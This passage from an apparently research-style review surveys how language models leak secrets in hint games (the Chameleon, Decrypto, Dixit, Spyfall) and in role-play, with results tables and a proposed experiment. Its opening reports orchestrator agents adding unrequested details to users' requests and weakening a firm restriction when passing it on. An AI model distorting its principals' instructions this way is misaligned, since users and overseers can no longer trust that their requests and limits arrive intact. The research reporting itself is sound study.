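A message can also mislead the receiver by adding details. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), orchestrators rewrote users' search requests for a sub-agent and added details the users had never mentioned. When GPT-5 added the item's medium to a request about a book newer than its training data, it was right only 4 to 6 percent of the time. The sub-agent receives one block of text and can't tell which parts came from the user. Rewording can also weaken a message. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports that a firm restriction survived every handover when passed on directly, but only 65.8 percent of handovers after a rewrite that put a deadline first or left the approval to someone else. The researchers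 chose these rewrites, so the figure measures how much damage such wording does, not how often agents use it.

Some losses that look like poor communication have a different cause. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. For the six models tested, between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent had learned was lost in the chain.

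Most of the rules missing from the notes were ones that the writers hadn't worked out. The curse of knowledge would instead predict that writers leave out rules because they seem too obvious to mention. Liu tested this by letting the writer of each note also read the full record of all earlier games, while still giving the next player only 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model.

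For each game, the designer also wrote a note of at most 300 characters, to check that a player who knew the rules could win. Liu reports that several of these notes stated every rule, but the test model still failed with them until they were reworded. The designer had understood the game but misjudged what a newcomer would make of the notes.

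## Hints that reveal a secret word: the Chameleon game

A clue in Codenames works if the partner understands it. In the Chameleon, a party game from 2017, the speaker also has to hide the secret word from one listener, without knowing which one.

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, worked out how well a team could do at this game and then had language models play it. The models usually gave the secret away. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models overestimate how hard their hints are for a given listener to understand, which would be the reverse of the curse of knowledge.

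### One round of the game

Everyone sees a category and a list of 16 words. All the players except one, the chameleon, learn which word is secret. Each player says one word related to the secret, in random order, and the chameleon has to bluff. Then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they accuse someone else. A chameleon who is caught gets one guess at the secret word and wins if it is correct.

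In one recorded game, the category was historical periods and the secret was the industrial revolution. The list also included the stone age, the Roman Empire, the Renaissance and the cold war. The four players said "factory", "steam", "textiles" and "coal". GPT-4.1 was on the team and had said "textiles". It voted for the player who had said "steam".

The team could have lost whichever way the vote went. Only the Victorian era fits "factory" nearly as well as the industrial revolution does, so a chameleon who heard that word could have said "steam" or "coal" without standing out, and could have named the secret if the others accused it anyway.

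### Hints that are too alike or too distinct

In Karabag and colleagues' theory, the team agrees beforehand on a method for choosing hints. The chameleon knows the method but not the secret. For each possible secret, the method gives every hint a probability. The more these probabilities change from one secret to another, the more the hints reveal about the secret.

If they hardly change, the team can't catch the chameleon. It can pick a hint at random from the average of all the methods' probabilities, and the result will look like anyone else's hint. Write N for the number of players, K for the number of words on the list, and α for the largest difference between the hint probabilities for any two words. The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The bound in the paper is

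P(team wins) ≤ 1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) · √((K − 1)α/K)

The steps of the proof actually give a coefficient of (N − 1)/N on the square root, but with either coefficient that term vanishes as α approaches zero, leaving 1/N, the chance of picking the chameleon at random. Hints with α = 0 do protect the secret, since the chameleon then has only a 1/K chance of guessing the word.

If the probabilities differ a lot between every pair of words, the team has the opposite problem. The chameleon can compare the words on the list two at a time, check which of the two better explains the hints it has heard, and keep the word that fits in every comparison. Each extra teammate supplies another hint, so the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially:

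P(team wins) ≤ 6(K − 1) · exp(−c(N − 1))

Here c is a positive number that grows as the hints for different words become easier to tell apart. The result is mainly about large groups. With 16 words, the factor in front is 90. For four players, the bound is therefore above 1, and rules nothing out, unless the hints for different words overlap very little. Experiments are needed to show whether three revealing hints are enough to lose a real game.

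The theory also gives a baseline, which is the win rate of a team whose members all say something uninformative and vote for the first player. In a four-player game, the first player is the chameleon a quarter of the time. The accused chameleon then has to guess the word blindly and is wrong 15 times out of 16, so the team wins 1/4 × 15/16 of its games, or about 23 percent. A team that wins less often than this would do better to ignore the secret word.

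### Ruling out a few words at a time

A team can beat 23 percent if each player takes the earlier hints into account. Karabag and colleagues propose a strategy in which each hint is a code for a set of words that might still be the secret. Each player who knows the secret removes a fixed number of words from the set, chosen at random from the other words. The chameleon has to remove words too, without knowing which one to keep.

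In the paper's example, four players start with ten words and remove two each, so six remain after the first two turns. The chameleon goes third and by chance removes the secret word. The team notices, the last player says nothing informative, and they all vote for the chameleon. It now knows that the secret is one of the two words it removed, so it has an even chance of guessing correctly. If the chameleon doesn't remove the secret, the team votes for the first player, as in the baseline.

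When the list has l(N + 1) words and each player removes l of them, the team's chance of winning is at least

((ln(N + 1) + 0.4)/N) · (l − 1)/l

For four players and 15 words, l is 3 and the bound is 33 percent, compared with 23 percent for saying nothing. The advantage over this baseline grows with the logarithm of the number of players.

Ordinary vocabulary doesn't have a word for every set of 12 historical periods, so real players can only approximate this. The hint "cities" would rule out the stone age but few other periods, while "factory" would rule out nearly all of them.

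### How six models played

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-player games for each pairing of a team with a chameleon. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model. Up to 17 games in a pairing were invalid, for instance because a model's reasoning ran too long, and the percentages exclude them.

| Team | Caught a chameleon of the same model | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Team won | Team won against a GPT-5 chameleon |
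|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% | 2% |
| Saying nothing informative | 25% | 6% | 23% | 23% |

Every team caught the chameleon more often than it would have by voting blindly, but won less often than it would have by saying nothing. GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, caught the chameleon, which was another copy of the model, in 64 percent of games but won none of them, because the chameleon named the secret word every time.

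With Llama 3.1, the team's win rate fell from 14 percent with three players to 3 percent with eight, below the respective baselines of 31 and 12 percent.

The first hint revealed the most. When Karabag and colleagues showed a GPT-4.1 chameleon only some of the hints from GPT-4.1 games, it guessed the secret about 85 percent of the time from the first teammate's hint alone, and about 95 percent of the time from all the hints together. Later hints revealed less when the chameleon saw them alone. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later players notice how much the others have given away and become more careful. A simpler explanation is that the first player has already used the obvious hint, such as "factory". The rules allow players to repeat a word, but a model that prefers a new one has to choose something less obvious.

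A chameleon can guess the secret word well without being a copy of its opponents. GPT-5 guessed it in at least 82 percent of the games in which other models' teams caught it. So shared associations, which helped the older Codenames programs never lose with their own copies, aren't the main reason chameleons guess well here. Karabag and colleagues also built a crude guesser that used no language model and just counted the web pages containing both the hint and each word on the list. After one GPT-4o hint, it picked the right word about 40 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance.

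### A middling level of caution

To find out why the hints were so revealing, Karabag and colleagues examined the hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text) of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They told the models how revealing to be, on a scale from 1 (very cryptic) to 10 (highly revealing), and recorded the hidden states across 700 games, just before the model gave its hint. The states lined up along a single direction in order of the instructed level.

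Karabag and colleagues then removed the instruction and checked where the states fell on that line. Llama 3.1's states were near level 6. The researchers take this to mean that the models believe they are balancing revealing and concealing, while other players can infer much more than the models intended.

They also used this line to change the hints directly, a method called steering. They subtracted the average state at level 9 from the average state at level 3, scaled up the result, and added it to the model's hidden state whenever the model gave a hint. The table compares steering with telling the model to aim for level 1 and with raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random. An unmodified copy of the same model plays the chameleon.

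| Change to the team | Llama 3.1: caught chameleon guessed the word | Llama 3.1: team won | Qwen3: caught chameleon guessed the word | Qwen3: team won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 6% | 71% | 11% |
| More randomness | 88% | 4% | 71% | 10% |
| Told to be very cryptic | 68% | 7% | 68% | 13% |
| Steered | 48% | 11% | 56% | 18% |

Steered teams gave vaguer hints. When the secret word was Machu Picchu, from a list of world wonders, Llama 3.1 said "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru" without steering and "mountain", "fog" and "terrain" with it. But even the steered teams won less often than a team that says nothing. Vaguer hints also made it harder for Llama 3.1 to identify the chameleon in the vote. Its rate of catching the chameleon fell from 44 percent to 21 percent with steering and to 22 percent with the instruction, which is the trade-off in the theory.

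The evidence that steering works better than an instruction is weak. The guessing rates are based only on games in which the team caught the chameleon. For Llama 3.1, that leaves about 22 games with the instruction and 21 with steering, so the difference between their rates, 68 and 48 percent, could be chance. Llama 3.1's fall from 86 to 48 percent is too large to be chance, but Qwen3's fall from 71 to 56 percent could be. Against a GPT-5 chameleon, steering lowered the guessing rate from 82 to 63 percent for Llama 3.1 but only from 91 to 88 percent for Qwen3.

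### Whether the models misjudge the listener

In the experiments, the hints were far too revealing for these listeners. We can't tell whether the models expected them to be less revealing, because nobody asked a model how likely the chameleon was to guess the word.

A hidden state near level 6 resembles that of a model told to aim for 6. A model in that state could expect the chameleon to succeed 40 percent of the time or 90 percent, or have no expectation at all, so the state isn't a forecast of the chameleon's success. The prompt alone may explain why the state is near level 6, since it has consecutive sentences about hints being too obvious and too cryptic.

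The instruction's weak effect is also evidence that a mistaken belief isn't the only problem. If a model had only misjudged the balance, telling it to ignore balance and be as cryptic as possible should have fixed its hints, but this barely changed Qwen3's hints. Perhaps the model can't easily find an obscure word that still fits, or doesn't follow this kind of instruction well.

Karabag and colleagues see the steering results as a sign that the models have the skill but don't use it. That may be right, since Llama 3.1 did produce "mountain" and "fog". But they steered Llama 3.1 with a strength of 16, when about 6 covers the whole range from cryptic to revealing. One of its steered hints for Burger King was "vessel", which is a poor hint rather than a subtle one. Steering at the same strength in a random direction would show how much of the improvement comes from concealment and how much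 from disrupting the model.

A model might also predict the guess correctly and give the hint anyway, perhaps because it prioritizes looking innocent over the second stage. In Decrypto, too, models often ignore the penalty for an interception. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models are poor at turning their beliefs into actions in several games, including this one.

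A test that is still missing would have a model predict, after giving its hint, how likely the chameleon is to guess the word. If the true rate were 85 percent, a prediction of 40 percent would be an inference error, with the model underestimating the listener, while a prediction of 85 percent would mean that the revealing hint had some other cause. The result is hard to predict, because models overestimate the eavesdropper when they have to predict its guess in Decrypto.

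A planning experiment in *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this test. The model that opened a three-player Chameleon game first proposed five possible hints. For each one, it predicted what the other two players would say and whom a judge would accuse, then gave the hint with the best predicted outcome.

Planning this way lowered the scores of three of the four fairly small models tested. Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.78 to −0.05, on a scale where planning with perfect predictions scores 1. When the models could look up real reactions in similar rounds from earlier games before predicting, all four did better than without planning, and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.87. So these models' unaided predictions about other players were bad enough to lower most of their scores. But the score depended only on the vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether the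 models judged their hints too obscure or too obvious.

### Newer models, and people

In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested newer models on a one-hint version of the game. The model is given a category, a list of 10 to 12 words and the secret, and writes a hint of up to five words. Three other language models then each play both teammate and chameleon. As a teammate who knows the secret, each has to pick the real hint out of a set that includes five decoys. As the chameleon, each has to pick the secret from the list. In the table, 0 is the score for a blind guess and 100 is certainty. The combined score rewards hints that teammates recognise but that don't reveal the secret to the chameleon.

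| Source of the hint | Teammate recognises it | Chameleon infers the secret | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

As in the full game, several strong models did worse than a player who just restates the category. When the secret word was "dog", on a list of animals, one model gave the hint "fetch", and the listeners were almost certain of the answer.

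However, the comparison with people isn't fair. The prompt for the models said the message should "strongly hint at the secret word" and told them to look for what "uniquely characterizes" it. The instructions for people warned them against naming the most distinctive feature if that would make the secret easy to guess. Avsian and Heck also collected three hints from people for each secret and scored only the best one. A model that wrote "fetch" was doing much of what the prompt asked, so these scores are weak evidence that newer models misjudge their listeners.

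Changing the procedure had a larger effect on some models than the cryptic instruction had on Qwen3. Avsian and Heck had models write a hint for the secret word, then a hint for that hint. For Gemma-3-27B, this cut the chameleon's score from 59 to 26, although the teammate's score also fell, from 92 to 63. For GPT-5.4, the chameleon's score rose from 50 to 68. Gemma-3-27B, at least, can produce more obscure hints with the right procedure.

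Avsian and Heck also had people play the chameleon. Individuals picked the right word 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 picked it about 85 percent of the time from the first hint in Karabag and colleagues' games. The hints and word lists differ, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that models choose hints to suit a human chameleon. Most descriptions of party games that a model learns from are about people. If a model pictures a human chameleon, it may be right that a hint is moderately obscure to that listener but wrong about who is listening.

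### Clues for some players but not all

The same bias towards obvious hints appears in a game with pictures. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) adapted the board game Dixit, in which a storyteller gives a clue to one of their cards and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players pick it. Across seven models, all the other players found the card in 52 to 76 percent of rounds, and none did in 1 to 8 percent. For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department".

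Letting the models remember earlier rounds made little difference. If a storyteller's only problem were misjudging what others could guess, it should learn from watching everyone find the card. This result, like the failed instruction, suggests that misjudgment isn't the whole problem.

In another version, two players had read the same set of stories, and each knew that the other had. The strongest models then gave 30 to 50 percent fewer obvious clues. But their references to a story often described the card so well that the remaining players recognised it too. Those models had correctly noted who knew the stories, so their clues are consistent with an inference error.

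Earlier studies of similar games also found revealing hints. Karabag and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Spyfall, a question-and-answer game, in which players relied on keywords that helped the spy. *LLMARENA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Undercover, where one player unknowingly has a slightly different word from the rest. Clues described the speaker's word accurately about 95 percent of the time, and only GPT-4 changed its clues to blend in after inferring that it was the odd one out.

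In more recent games of Spyfall, models didn't always give the secret away. Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Multicultural Spyfall*, ran 9,000 five-player games in four languages, with 30 possible secrets in each. When the secret was an ordinary place and the game was in English, 67 percent of the spies' guesses were right. For local foods, the figure ranged from 24 percent in Egyptian Arabic to 52 percent in Chinese. Across all the games, about seven in ten of the team's wins came from a wrong guess by the spy, whereas Chameleon teams nearly always lost when the chameleon guessed. Spyfall teams probably did better because the list of secrets was longer and because a spy may guess too early, while a chameleon guesses after hearing every hint.

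Some of those secrets stayed hidden because of gaps in the team's knowledge. Spies identified loloh cemcem, a traditional Indonesian drink, in only 9 percent of their guesses. Some of the weaker models on the team had answered questions as if it were fried food.

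## Predicting an eavesdropper's guess: the Decrypto game

Karabag and colleagues never asked their Chameleon players how likely a hint was to give the word away. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster asked the speaker in another game of hints a similar question. Most of the models they tested answered that the eavesdropper would work out everything, whereas Karabag and colleagues suggest that models think their hints are more obscure than they are.

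### One turn of the game

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve, the eavesdropper, never sees, such as 1 hill, 2 library, 3 material and 4 marriage. Each turn, Alice gets a code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit, in order. For the code 1-4-3, she might say "slope", "wedding" and "fabric". Bob and Eve both hear the hints and guess the code, and then everyone learns the right answer.

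Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and they win if they last eight turns. Hints must therefore be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve, and both kinds of failure count in a single game.

On the first turn, the hint "wedding" may well make Eve think of marriage, but she can't tell that marriage is number 4. She has to guess among 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible codes, so her chance of being right is about 4 percent however obvious the hints are. Once she has seen the code, she knows that "wedding" goes with 4. If Alice later says "ceremony", Eve can connect it to "wedding" and guess 4 without knowing the keyword.

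So good hints for the same keyword should have little in common. One of Lupu and colleagues' hints for "star" is "clone", because users of the software site GitHub can star a project or clone it. Bob can find that link because he can see "star". If Eve has only heard "sun" for that number, she learns very little from "clone".

### Clear to Bob and clear to Eve

Four language models played as Alice and Bob, each paired with a copy of itself. So did Word2Vec and GloVe, the programs that represent words as numbers and that lost games of Codenames when paired with each other. In Decrypto, these two programs picked their hints at random from the 16 nouns closest to the keyword, leaving out any closer to another keyword. The table shows each team's results over 96 games with Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. The two loss columns come from separate sets of games, so they can add up to slightly more than 100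 percent.

| Alice and Bob | Lost through Bob's mistakes | Lost through Eve's interceptions | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0% | 85% | 6.0 |
| GloVe | 0% | 85% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 3% | 95% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 98% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 89% | 3.8 |

In ten games against the same Eve, pairs of people won four and lasted 6.9 turns on average. Their failures were split almost evenly between 11 mistakes by the human Bobs and 12 interceptions by Eve. The language models' hints almost always led Bob to the right code, but they also helped Eve guess it.

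The published transcripts show how this happens. Llama 3.1 8B had already used "steed", "charger" and "mount" as hints for "horse". It then gave "beast", even though one more interception would lose it the game. In another game, Llama 3.1 70B wrote that its hints shouldn't be too obvious and changed its hint for "equipment" from "toolkit" to "hardware". But Eve already knew that "machine" went with that word's number, and "hardware" is at least as easy to link to "machine" as "toolkit" is.

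Word2Vec and GloVe also played well together, although they represent words with different numbers. Bob's mistakes ended only 1 percent of games with Word2Vec as Alice and GloVe as Bob, and 8 percent with the roles swapped. Choosing hints from a wider range of words makes them harder for Eve to interpret, but also harder for a Bob whose numbers differ from Alice's. For example, "oil" is GloVe's 50th closest word to "fire" but isn't among Word2Vec's closest thousand. A GloVe Alice could therefore give "oil" as a hint that another copy of GloVe would interpret easily, but a Word2Vec Bob would have little basis for connecting it to "fire". Once the range went above 128 words, Bob's mistakes ended most games between the two programs.

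Lupu and colleagues also replayed the ten human games with a model in Bob's place. A game ends after two mistakes, so the worst possible total is 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, averaged 12.7 mistakes, close to the human total of 11. GPT-4o averaged 17.3, although it had hardly ever misunderstood another model. People seem to have kept their codes from Eve partly by using associations that another person would recognize but most of these models would miss. But ten games is a small sample, and the hints were written for human teammates.

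Those hints were less safe from stronger eavesdroppers. With DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Eve, the human pairs would have won 20 percent of their games according to the paper's results table, but 33 percent according to its text.

### Asking Alice what Eve will guess

In the perspective-taking experiment, the researchers asked Alice, after she had given her hints, to predict which code Eve would guess. If Alice named the real code, she was predicting an interception. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, and o1 at its high reasoning setting. All except Llama 3.1 70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, while Eve succeeded on about 52 percent of turns.

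The models predicted interceptions even on the first turn. In one published answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began its list of what Eve knew with the four keywords and their numbers. It then matched "slope" to hill, "ceremony" to marriage and "fabric" to material, and predicted that Eve would guess 1-4-3. In the same game, o1 also described Eve matching the hints to the keywords. Llama 3.1 70B wrote that Eve didn't know the keywords and would probably guess at random, so it predicted 2-3-4, a reasonable guess for Eve even though it wasn't the actual code.

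This is direct evidence of an access error. In most of the other experiments, researchers have to infer from a bad message or a wrong choice what the model thought its listener knew. Here, two of the models wrote down what they thought Eve knew, and their accounts included information that only Alice and Bob had.

The rules Alice received call the keywords secret without explicitly stating that Eve can't see them, so the researchers tried a prompt stating that Eve doesn't know the keywords or even the set of possible keywords. In the one answer they published, o1 acknowledged this but reasoned that Eve would still think of hill, marriage and material, and would turn them into 1-4-3 using "some consistent numbering system". The reminder corrected o1's assumption about the keywords but not about their numbers, which are also private. This one answer shows that the error can persist after a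 reminder, but not how often it does.

### How much the predictions prove

The comparison with the true rate of 52 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Eve has a 52 percent chance of guessing the real code, with the other 48 percent spread over all the wrong ones. Anyone who has to predict her guess with a single code should name the real one every time, even though she will miss it almost half the time. In fact, Lupu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B predicted Eve's guesses less accurately than the other models. To find out whether a model overestimates Eve on later turns, they would have had to ask it for the probability that she guesses the code.

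The first turn is better evidence. A model that thought Eve was guessing blindly would have no reason to prefer the real code to the other 23, and the written answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 show why they did prefer it. The first turn also suits the weighted average that Camerer and colleagues used. Eve has a 4 percent chance without the numbered keywords, but with them she would do about as well as Bob, who was nearly always right when a capable model played him. These chances are so far apart that a model predicting an interception on every first turn must have a weight w close to 1, where 1 is the full curse of knowledge. The paper gives no separate rate for first turns, so we can't calculate w for each model.

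### Expecting an interception and giving the hint anyway

Lupu and colleagues call the result a double failure. Alice misjudges what Eve knows, and she has given hints that she then predicts will fail. If Eve had a 52 percent chance of intercepting on each turn, Alice and Bob would survive eight turns in only about 3 percent of games, even if Bob never made a mistake. If Alice expects Eve to intercept, she should try vaguer hints, even if Bob sometimes misses them.

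The curse of knowledge therefore can't explain the hints by itself. If Alice thought Eve understood everything Bob understood, she would choose hints that Bob gets only about half the time. The models chose hints that Bob almost always got, as if Eve weren't there.

The models may not have considered Eve until they were asked about her. The researchers asked for the prediction only after Alice had committed to her hints, then removed the question and answer from the conversation before the next turn. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer included the sentence "I realize my hints were quite straightforward", which suggests that it hadn't considered Eve earlier. If so, it chose its hints with only Bob in mind, rather than giving the code away despite predicting that Eve would guess it. When asked about Eve, it then predicted her guess as if she had Bob's information.

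### What a second eavesdropper would think

In two further tests, the model plays Eve. The tests adapt an experiment in which a child opens a sweet packet and finds something else inside, such as pencils. The child is then asked what they thought was in the packet before opening it, and what a friend who hasn't looked would think. In the Decrypto version, Eve guesses the four keywords from the hints so far, and the researchers then show her the real ones. They ask what she thought the keywords were before she saw them, or what a second eavesdropper would think they are.

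The model gets a weak pass if it doesn't answer with the real keywords, and a strong pass if it repeats Eve's original guess. The researchers count only turns on which that guess was wrong. Most models usually got a weak pass, but none got a strong pass more than 10 percent of the time.

A strong pass is too strict a standard for questions about a second eavesdropper, who could reasonably guess "mountain" where the first guessed "hill", so the weak passes matter more here. Right after seeing the keywords, most models could still say that another eavesdropper would think of something else. Yet all but one of the models seemed not to take this into account when predicting Eve's guess.

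The difference may arise because asking what someone thinks the keywords are draws attention to what that person knows, while predicting Eve's guess looks like a puzzle the model can solve itself. The model may then report its own solution as hers.

The passes on the weak test also count against the paper's comparison of the models with children under five. Young children in the sweet-packet experiment typically say they thought all along that the packet held pencils, an answer that would fail even the weak test.

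Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models have got worse at this kind of task. They suspect that training on problems with checkable answers pushes models to give a definite answer even when the right one is "Eve has to guess". Their evidence for a decline is mainly the contrast with one older model, Llama 3.1 70B. But GPT-4o, which came out before Llama 3.1 and isn't a reasoning model, also predicted an interception on nearly every turn, so something other than reasoning must explain at least some of the error.

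### Why the two games seem to disagree

Models give away too much in both games. The disagreement is over what they expect their listeners to make of the hints.

| | Chameleon | Decrypto |
|---|---|---|
| What the eavesdropper sees | The hints and a list of 16 words that includes the secret | The hints and the codes from past turns, but no keywords |
| Evidence of what the speaker expects | The model's hidden states | The model's written prediction |
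| When researchers collected it | As the model gave its hint | After the model had given its hints |
| What researchers concluded | The model thinks its hints are fairly obscure | The model thinks its hints are transparent |

The conflict may not exist within any one model. Karabag and colleagues based their conclusion largely on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, the only model in Decrypto that didn't expect Eve to succeed on nearly every turn. GPT-4o played both games, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B may tend to underestimate eavesdroppers while the other models tend to overestimate them.

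The word list could also reconcile the results if a model always assumes that its listener is choosing from the words the model can see. In Decrypto, this assumption is an access error and would look like the curse of knowledge. In the Chameleon, the assumption is true, and a model that expected the chameleon to guess the secret would seem to have good judgment because it would usually be right.

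If the models do have this habit, they don't think their Chameleon hints are obscure, and those hints need another explanation. The evidence that they do think the hints are obscure is weaker than the Decrypto evidence, because it comes only from hidden states. In Decrypto, the models were at least asked about the listener, but they answered after choosing their hints, so their predictions don't show what they expected when they chose them.

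*SocialGym* (2026) adds a case that neither account of the speaker's expectations explains well. In its version of the Chameleon, players discuss their suspicions after giving their clues. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but they named it during the discussion in 70 and 96 percent of their games, respectively, while explaining how the other players' clues fitted it. A model can't think that the secret word is an obscure hint, and if it expected the chameleon to understand, it had good reason to leave the word out. More likely, it was focusing on its argument and not considering who would hear it.

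### Newer models

The models in the perspective-taking experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The 2026 ICML version of the paper still reports that reasoning models do worse than older ones, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same result.

Other tests suggest that newer models track what people know better than older ones do. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* compares models on a measure that gives credit for a scenario only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all score above 60, while people score 87.5. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models' answers to psychologists' tests more reliable, which is hard to reconcile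 with a general decline.

In the Director Task, too, recent GPT models rarely made real access errors once the instructions were clear, so it would be surprising if today's best models still wrote that Eve knows the keywords. It is less certain that they would choose better hints. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* found that most of the models it tested could say what a character could understand but still let the character use hidden information.

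### An experiment that would decide

To settle the question, researchers could have the same models play both games and estimate the eavesdropper's chance of success as a percentage. They would ask for this estimate after the model chooses a hint but before it gives it, and again afterwards. The eavesdropper would see the word list (numbered in Decrypto) in only half the rounds, and the speaker would always know whether the eavesdropper could see it. Other models and people would then play the eavesdropper to measure the true success rates.

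Mirakhor (2026) shows that it is practical to ask models such questions during a game. The study asked models for their beliefs at fixed points in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which some players are secretly impostors, and found the answers well calibrated. Researchers could estimate the true rate more quickly by scoring single hints, as Avsian and Heck did. Their example of a good hint is "rabbit" for "hat", which makes sense to someone who knows the secret but doesn't point others to it.

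If a model's predictions stay high when the eavesdropper has no list, it makes an access error. If they are too low when the eavesdropper has one, it makes the inference error that Karabag and colleagues suspect. A model could also predict both cases correctly and still give revealing hints. The researchers could then show the model its prediction and let it revise the hint before anyone hears it. If the second hint is safer, the model had the information it needed to protect the secret but hadn't used it.

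## Private information that leaks into role-play and stories

Hints in the Chameleon and Decrypto have to depend on the secret word, but other texts shouldn't depend on private information at all. A game character who didn't hear a remark shouldn't repeat it, even if the model playing the character can read it. If a model holds a secret word while writing a story about something else, the word shouldn't affect the plot. Researchers tested both cases in 2026 and found that private information affected what most of the models wrote.

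### Repeating what the character never heard

A game or simulation may keep a record of each scene, including who said what, who could hear it and which languages each character speaks. It passes this record to a language model that writes lines for one character at a time, so the model's input includes information that the character doesn't have.

Xiao Zhang wrote 480 short scenes of this kind for *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In one, Alex says the glove is in the church, and the record marks this as inaudible to a volunteer called Mira. A companion then asks Mira what she found out about the item and its location. She should say she doesn't know. Qwen3.5-9B, speaking as Mira, replied that Alex had mentioned the glove in the church, though he "wasn't speaking to me directly".

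A model might name the church by luck, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In this scene's twin, the broom is in the stairwell. Net use is the share of replies that mention the scene's own fact minus the share that mention the twin's. If 70 percent of replies mentioned the glove or the church and 3 percent mentioned the broom or the stairwell, net use would be 67 percentage points. A model that ignored the remark and guessed would mention the twin's fact as often as the true one, so its net use would be about zero.

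Zhang ran the main test on 11 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with reasoning switched off. Net use averaged 67 points when the remark was in a language the character didn't speak and 72 points when it was in English but out of earshot. Every model scored above 45 in both cases. When Zhang replaced the remark with noise, 0.3 percent of replies mentioned the hidden fact.

Net use was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, not what it was. Characters also used private messages they couldn't read (72 points) and actions they couldn't see (61 points). In another test, four of the models had to choose which of two places to search, and moving the hidden object from one to the other changed their choices by 49 to 63 points.

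### Stating the limit and crossing it

To test whether the models had simply misread the record, Zhang asked each one in a separate call, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the remark. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87 percent of scenes, while GLM-4.7-Flash answered every time that the character understood. Net use was 68 points in the scenes where the answer was correct, so misreading doesn't explain the leak. For speech out of earshot, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano were right in only 34 and 54 percent of scenes, so some of their leaks probably come from misreading.

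Sometimes a character says it doesn't know something, then reveals it in the same reply. One character complained that it couldn't understand a word two people were saying, then added that it was something about the parking lot.

The way the record states the limit explains part of the effect. In the main foreign-language test, the record only listed the languages the character knew, so the model had to infer that the character didn't speak Japanese, for example. Stating outright that the character didn't speak the language lowered net use by 33 points, but six models still leaked at between 39 and 69 points.

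Zhang calls the result a curse of knowledge. In the terms used here it is mostly an output leak, because most of the models didn't overestimate what the character knew when Zhang asked them. But another condition weakens that evidence. When Zhang told the models to begin by listing only what the character could perceive and understand, six of the 11 listed the unheard remark as heard in 39 to 93 percent of cases. Nine of the 11 had usually answered the direct question about hearing correctly, so at least four of those six must be among them. The same model may therefore deny that Mira heard Alex when asked directly, yet include his remark in a list of what she heard. It isn't clear which answer is closer to whatever guides the model when it speaks as Mira.

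Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found a similar gap for facts that models know from training. They had six models play 40 real and fictional characters and asked whether each character knew of something outside their time or world, such as a modern concept for a historical figure. GPT-5.5 correctly said no 87 percent of the time. When it then answered multiple-choice questions about the same things, it correctly chose the option to decline only 45 percent of the time. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the gap because it invites a factually correct answer, but Zhang's study used open questions and found leaks too.

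### The models that kept the limit

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and one large open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives net use in percentage points when the companion asked directly what had been said. That question produced the most leaks, so the average for the 11 smaller models is higher here than in the main result. The last column shows how often a model passed on the remark when its character had access to it.

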